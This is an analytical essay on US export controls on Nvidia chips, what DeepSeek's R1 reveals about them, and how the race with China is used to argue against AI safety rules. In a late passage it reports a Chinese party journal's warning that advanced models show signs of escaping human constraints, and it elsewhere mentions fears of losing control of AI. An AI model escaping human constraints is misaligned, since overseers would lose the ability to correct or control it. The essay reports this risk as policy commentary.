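Huang's argument is strongest on software. Developers find Nvidia's programming tools much easier to use than Huawei's, so many would probably stay with Nvidia if they could. But his argument also depends on Beijing letting them. Rhodium Group doubted in mid-2025 that it would, because China's leaders did not want to depend on a rival for something so important, and the chips held up in Hong Kong suggest Rhodium was right. Huang could answer that the controls made Beijing so determined to avoid that dependence. Rhodium partly agrees, since it thinks the October 2022 rules greatly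 accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. But if the rules did have that effect, allowing sales again three years later may not undo it.

### What R1 can show

The Guardian's market story in January 2025 wrongly dated the ban on the H800 to "last October", which would be October 2024. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that China could import H800s only until the October 2023 update to the controls. The Guardian's date would have allowed DeepSeek to keep buying the chips until about two months before it published V3, but new supplies had actually been illegal for over a year by then.

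DeepSeek could have bought the 2,048 H800 chips it used for V3 lawfully, before the October 2023 ban. Naughton called the chips officially banned, which was true when DeepSeek used them for V3 but probably misleading about how it got them. DeepSeek's V3 paper does not give purchase dates, so a lawful purchase is plausible but unproven.

R1 is therefore good evidence against the October 2022 rule, which left a chip nearly as good as the H100 on sale for about a year. It shows much less about the October 2023 rule, which could stop companies from adding chips to Chinese data centres but could not remove the ones already there. The effect of that rule should grow as models need more compute and old chips fall behind. R1 came out before the H20 ban, so it cannot show whether the ban worked.

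DeepSeek also had more hardware than the V3 cluster. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points to 10,000 older Nvidia A100s that the company acquired before the controls. These could have supported earlier experiments that DeepSeek's published training cost leaves out. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, told Congress that he saw some merit in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls were failing, but he rejected the idea that this efficiency made huge numbers of advanced chips unnecessary.

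The argument that scarcity made DeepSeek ingenious is probably true in part. DeepSeek would have had less reason to work around slow links if it had owned H100s. But AI developers were becoming more efficient long before the controls. The Wire China published an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months for 12 years. At that rate, the same performance takes about a third as much computing power a year later, so ordinary progress could explain the low end of DeepSeek's estimated three- to seventeenfold saving.

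IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that with more chips a company can run more experiments, generate more data and serve more users.

### Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese production

Some investors sold shares in January 2025 because they thought China would need fewer American chips, according to the Guardian Weekly. Chinese companies' orders soon suggested otherwise. Before the April ban, three of them had ordered more than 1.3 million Nvidia H20 chips for over $16bn, IFP reports. Those orders would have more than doubled China's stock of the chip.

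China's own chips could not fill the gap at that point. Rhodium Group reports an internal US government estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025. Other estimates reached 700,000 or more because they included parts Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through two little-known Chinese firms. Nvidia had already shipped over 3.6 million Blackwell chips by mid-2025. The TSMC episode was a serious failure of enforcement, but it also suggests that Huawei could not yet get enough parts from Chinese factories. Domestic chips have since gained ground in China. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to better products, since Beijing has also kept foreign chips out.

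Smuggling makes the controls weaker in practice than on paper. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The case is unproven, and a single investigation is little evidence of how much smuggling occurs overall.

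The controls probably explain part of America's large lead in computing power, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and by late 2026 Beijing was itself restricting H200 chips. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unrestricted access to chips, so the fact that they stay within months of the leading models doesn't prove that the controls failed.

Chinese companies have also been able to rent American chips in other countries. BIS restricted this on 19 November 2026 with a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of calculating speed. That is roughly 760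 H100s, or a little over a third of the computing power DeepSeek used for V3. The rule also requires licences for shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so the Chinese models of 2026 cannot show how well their developers would do without rented American chips.

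## The race with China as an argument against safety rules

Export controls protect America's lead in AI by slowing China down. Opponents of safety rules also appeal to this lead, arguing that China will overtake American companies if regulation slows them down. The Guardian rejected this argument in an editorial the day before Nvidia's shares crashed, but the argument has since become a regular part of American policy.

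### The case for not slowing down

Marc Andreessen, the investor who called DeepSeek AI's Sputnik moment, made the argument in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces similar claims to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

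The argument is most persuasive if AI is about to improve very fast. The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) might be able to turn it into lasting military and economic superiority, so a lead of a few months could decide which government sets the terms for everyone else. If so, a safety rule that delayed America by those months would do far more harm than good, however sensible it was otherwise. According to Transformer, this view spread among President Biden's officials after ChatGPT appeared. They mainly responded by restricting China's access to chips, and they kept their safety requirements for American developers, so a person can fear losing the race without wanting deregulation.

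Trump's advisers have tended to treat the race as a competition for market share rather than a race to build AGI first. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks said winning meant that the world ran on American technology rather than China's. Such a competition has no set end, so having the best model a few months early matters less than it would in a race to AGI, and rules that discourage businesses from using AI matter more.

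Vice-President JD Vance took the argument to an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), records him warning that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also argued that restrictions would unfairly help established companies, and he credited America's light regulation for its heavy investment in research. The Washington Times (2025) reported his best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Vance did warn that authoritarian regimes had used stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. But much of his case did not depend on China, since small companies struggle with the cost of complying with rules whoever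 their competitors are.

In the United States the dispute has been mostly about state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters said that America would lose to China without it (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The ban failed in Congress. California then enacted SB 53, a safety law for the largest developers, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against what he called a patchwork of state rules (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) quotes the order's argument that, to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

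Trump told reporters that there was "only going to be one winner", according to the Associated Press report *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (Nashua Telegraph, 2025). He said Chinese companies could get approval from one central government, while American ones might need it from 50 states. This is a reasonable complaint about 50 different laws, but it supports having one national law rather than none. Trump's comparison also assumes that Chinese companies need their government's approval.

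No strict national law followed. Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet* reported in May 2026 that Trump had dropped, at the industry's request, an order to regulate AI models. When a reporter asked him in September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Chen (2026) described the exchange in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that drew on a Reuters report.

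### The Guardian's answer

John Naughton attacked the argument long before R1, writing in a 2021 column that panic about China helped the technology giants avoid scrutiny. The Guardian (2025) went further in its 26 January editorial, *The Guardian view on DeepSeek and a global AI race*, which concluded that "the greatest risk isn't falling behind. It's losing control entirely". This is almost the reverse of Andreessen's sentence.

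The editorial accepted that there was a race and that it mattered for global influence, but argued that competing without shared rules would raise the chance of a catastrophe for every country involved. It cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning about the speed of progress. It also said that open-source AI spreads the benefits widely but gives criminals and hostile states the same tools. It called for an international framework to prevent misuse, but did not explain how to get Beijing or Moscow to join. A supporter of the race argument can therefore reply that, if uncontrolled AI is the greatest danger, rules that bind only American companies do nothing to stop a Chinese company from building it.

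Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, explained the danger more fully in an interview with the Guardian's Dan Milmo. He argued that a developer can be careful while it believes it is far ahead, because it will still finish first. Once it believes a rival has drawn level, it has to speed up, and safety is likely to suffer. On this reasoning, R1 made AI more dangerous by narrowing the gap, even if the model itself was harmless.

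Bengio's point can support quite different policies, such as an agreement that slows both countries, or chip controls that widen America's lead so that it can use some of the extra time for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something close to the second. That policy works only if the leading country does become more careful, and Trump's answer in September is a bad sign, since he treated America's lead as a reason not to slow down.

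The editorial said that R1's "source code is public", but the full training code was not. This error does little to weaken the editorial's argument, because anyone with the skill and hardware can still modify R1 by training its weights further.

The editorial's other, more serious mistake was to say that one of Biden's last acts was to clamp down on open-source AI, and that Trump later rescinded the order. It seems to have confused two measures. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which Biden had issued in October 2023. That order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and told officials to study open weights, but it did not restrict their publication. Biden's late measure was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule of January 2025 that covered chips and the weights of the most advanced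 closed models but exempted open weights. Trump had not withdrawn it when the editorial appeared. The editorial therefore gave readers a false example of an American government restricting open-source AI on security grounds.

### Would safety rules cost America its lead?

David Sacks took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. But OpenAI released o1, the model that R1 roughly matched, while the order was in force, and R1 came out on the day Trump revoked the order. American companies might have been further ahead without it, but it plainly did not stop them from leading.

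The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He considered SB 53 and similar bills, which require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause a disaster such as a biological attack. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, spend $5m and $15m a year respectively, and he allowed $25m for a company to do the same work. He expected a future model, GPT-6, to cost at least $25bn to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the true figure nearer to 1%. He added another 1% for the rules that campaigners were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits.

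Alexander put America's advantage in computing power at ten to one, which he thought was worth one to two years of progress. A 2% rise in costs would cut the advantage to about 9.8 to one. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, that would shorten the lead by three to six days.

One to two years now looks too long an estimate of America's lead, since the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the leaders. That makes extra cost even less important. If ten times the compute gives a lead of only about three months, doubling the cost of training would lose America about one month. But a rule that made a company wait two months for approval would use up most of a three-month lead, however little the approval cost. So Alexander's conclusion is sound for laws about disclosure and testing, but not for a licence or a long compulsory review.

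Alexander made an exception for laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He thought such duties could discourage small organisations from using AI at all. He expected China to compete hardest on applications, where an advantage in chips would not make up for slow adoption. The race argument therefore works better against laws like Colorado's than against safety laws like SB 53, though opponents of state regulation have used it against both.

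Safety rules might even help America in the race. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their unreleased weights from theft, and campaigners want chips to carry location tags, which would make smuggling harder. Alexander also thinks modest rules now could prevent an accident that would frighten a government into imposing much harsher ones. He supports the safety movement, however, and these benefits are harder to estimate than the costs.

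Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice", and he argues that it rests on three mistaken assumptions. One is that a lead lasts. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that countries should not give up permanent safety for a temporary advantage. His argument holds for individual American models, whose advantages have been brief, but American companies have kept releasing better ones, so the overall lead has lasted.

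Abiri also disputes that regulation slows innovation much. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, including a review that found they generally had small effects on competitiveness. A delay of a few months usually did little harm to companies in those industries. His claim that investment flows towards regulated markets does not fit AI well, because the United States, which regulates lightly, has received most of the world's new AI computing power. America's capital markets and chip companies partly explain this, but it is not evidence that strict rules attract investment.

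The third assumption is that deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri expects it to make a country less safe, first by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then by making biological weapons easier to get, and eventually by leading to systems that nobody can control. His argument is strongest here, because American companies' models can do harm in America whether or not China is behind in the race. But it doesn't show that every safety rule reduces those risks, and a supporter of the race argument could accept a few strict rules on biological weapons while opposing the rest.

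The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci drew a different lesson in a New York Times column, where she wrote that she thought DeepSeek showed America's restrictive AI policy was misconceived. She and Abiri both start from the fact that AI spreads quickly. Tufekci concluded that it was futile to try to keep the technology in American hands, whereas Abiri thought a lead would be too brief to be worth giving up safety for. These conclusions are compatible, since a government that cannot contain AI still has to decide what companies at home may do with it.

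### Conviction or lobbying

Technology companies have used competition with China to seek government money and oppose regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year, testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. His answer is a good example of what Naughton later complained about.

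The requests have since grown. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety testing before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found companies using the same argument against antitrust and privacy rules. By May 2026 a group backed by technology figures was paying influencers to present China as a threat, according to a WIRED report described in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026).

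An argument that justifies so many unrelated requests deserves suspicion, but it can be true even if companies profit from it. Transformer accepts that some people who make it have honest concerns. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the policy work on China that the article describes.

Amodei's position is the strongest evidence against the view that the race with China is only an excuse to avoid rules, because he wants both safety regulation and strict chip controls. In September 2026 he proposed that the industry "pace the frontier", meaning control how fast the most advanced AI develops. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, but called the phrase "incredibly hollow". Companies that wanted only to avoid regulation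 would be unlikely to have suggested it. The companies might still gain if new rules kept smaller rivals out. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advised taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become an excuse to entrench American companies or increase rivalry with Beijing.

The Guardian wrote about this mixture of motives the same month, in an article that ChinaTechNews reposted as *China bogeyman looms large over American firms’ AI doomsday scenario* (2026). The next day 观察者网's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), from the Chinese news site known in English as Guancha, summarised a Guardian report that appears to be the same one. According to this summary, the Guardian found that Trump was repeating what the AI industry had said for years. It attributed the industry's fear of China partly to financial self-interest and partly to a hawkish view of foreign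 policy with deep roots in Silicon Valley. An expert told the paper that Anthropic had tied AI safety to economic competition by promoting chip controls together with safety measures, although people could discuss safety and competition separately. This is a more careful position than Naughton's in 2021, and it fits Amodei better.

One test of sincerity is whether people protect America's lead when doing so requires a sacrifice. Alexander noticed that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, also favoured selling advanced chips to China. He cites an estimate that large sales would cut America's advantage in newly added computing power from between 10 and 31 times China's to about twice China's, a far greater loss than 2%. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 the same month he signed the order against state laws. Sacks can reply that he wants Chinese AI to run on American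 chips, which is consistent with his idea of winning, but a few days' delay for safety testing could hardly lose a race defined that way.

Even Amodei's version leaves much unexplained. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which abilities the lead must cover, how large it must be, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these other factors, there would be little reason to assume that the United States could still control it.

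### Would China race on without rules?

The race argument depends on a prediction that China will not slow down, whatever America does. China already regulates AI heavily in some respects. The Guardian's editorial noted that R1 had to conform to "core socialist values". But those rules protect the Communist party's control over information, and a government can censor a chatbot strictly while letting developers build dangerous systems.

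Beijing's economic plans don't look much like a sprint towards AGI. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on getting industries to use AI and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore" paths to general AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the Communist party sees AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. Transformer also found no concerted government effort to bring computing power under central control, which a state AGI project would require. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks the strategy suits a country with strong industry and few advanced chips. If she is right, the restraint may be due more to a shortage of chips than to caution, and it could end if chips became plentiful. However, the heads of several Chinese companies,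 including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI.

Chinese reactions to the American alarm of September 2026 were mostly dismissive. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) describes companies that regarded loss of control as an American problem and were trying to overtake the United States. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing called some of the warnings "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. This is consistent with Bengio's reasoning about how a country that believes it is behind would act.

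American talk of a race may also discourage caution in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is a single anecdote, but advocates of safety rules in Washington face a similar difficulty when they have to answer the question "what about China?"

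By November 2026 the official tone in Beijing had changed. On 3 November the state planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. That month the Communist party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on these risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. It is now hard to argue that Chinese leaders ignore the danger, though neither the essay nor the promised laws yet slow any developer.

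Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Just before they met, Liu and Widder (2026) had complained in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that the preoccupation with who was winning left basic questions unasked. According to Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. None of these accounts mentions a limit on how fast either country's companies may develop AI, so nobody has yet tested whether China would slow down if America did.
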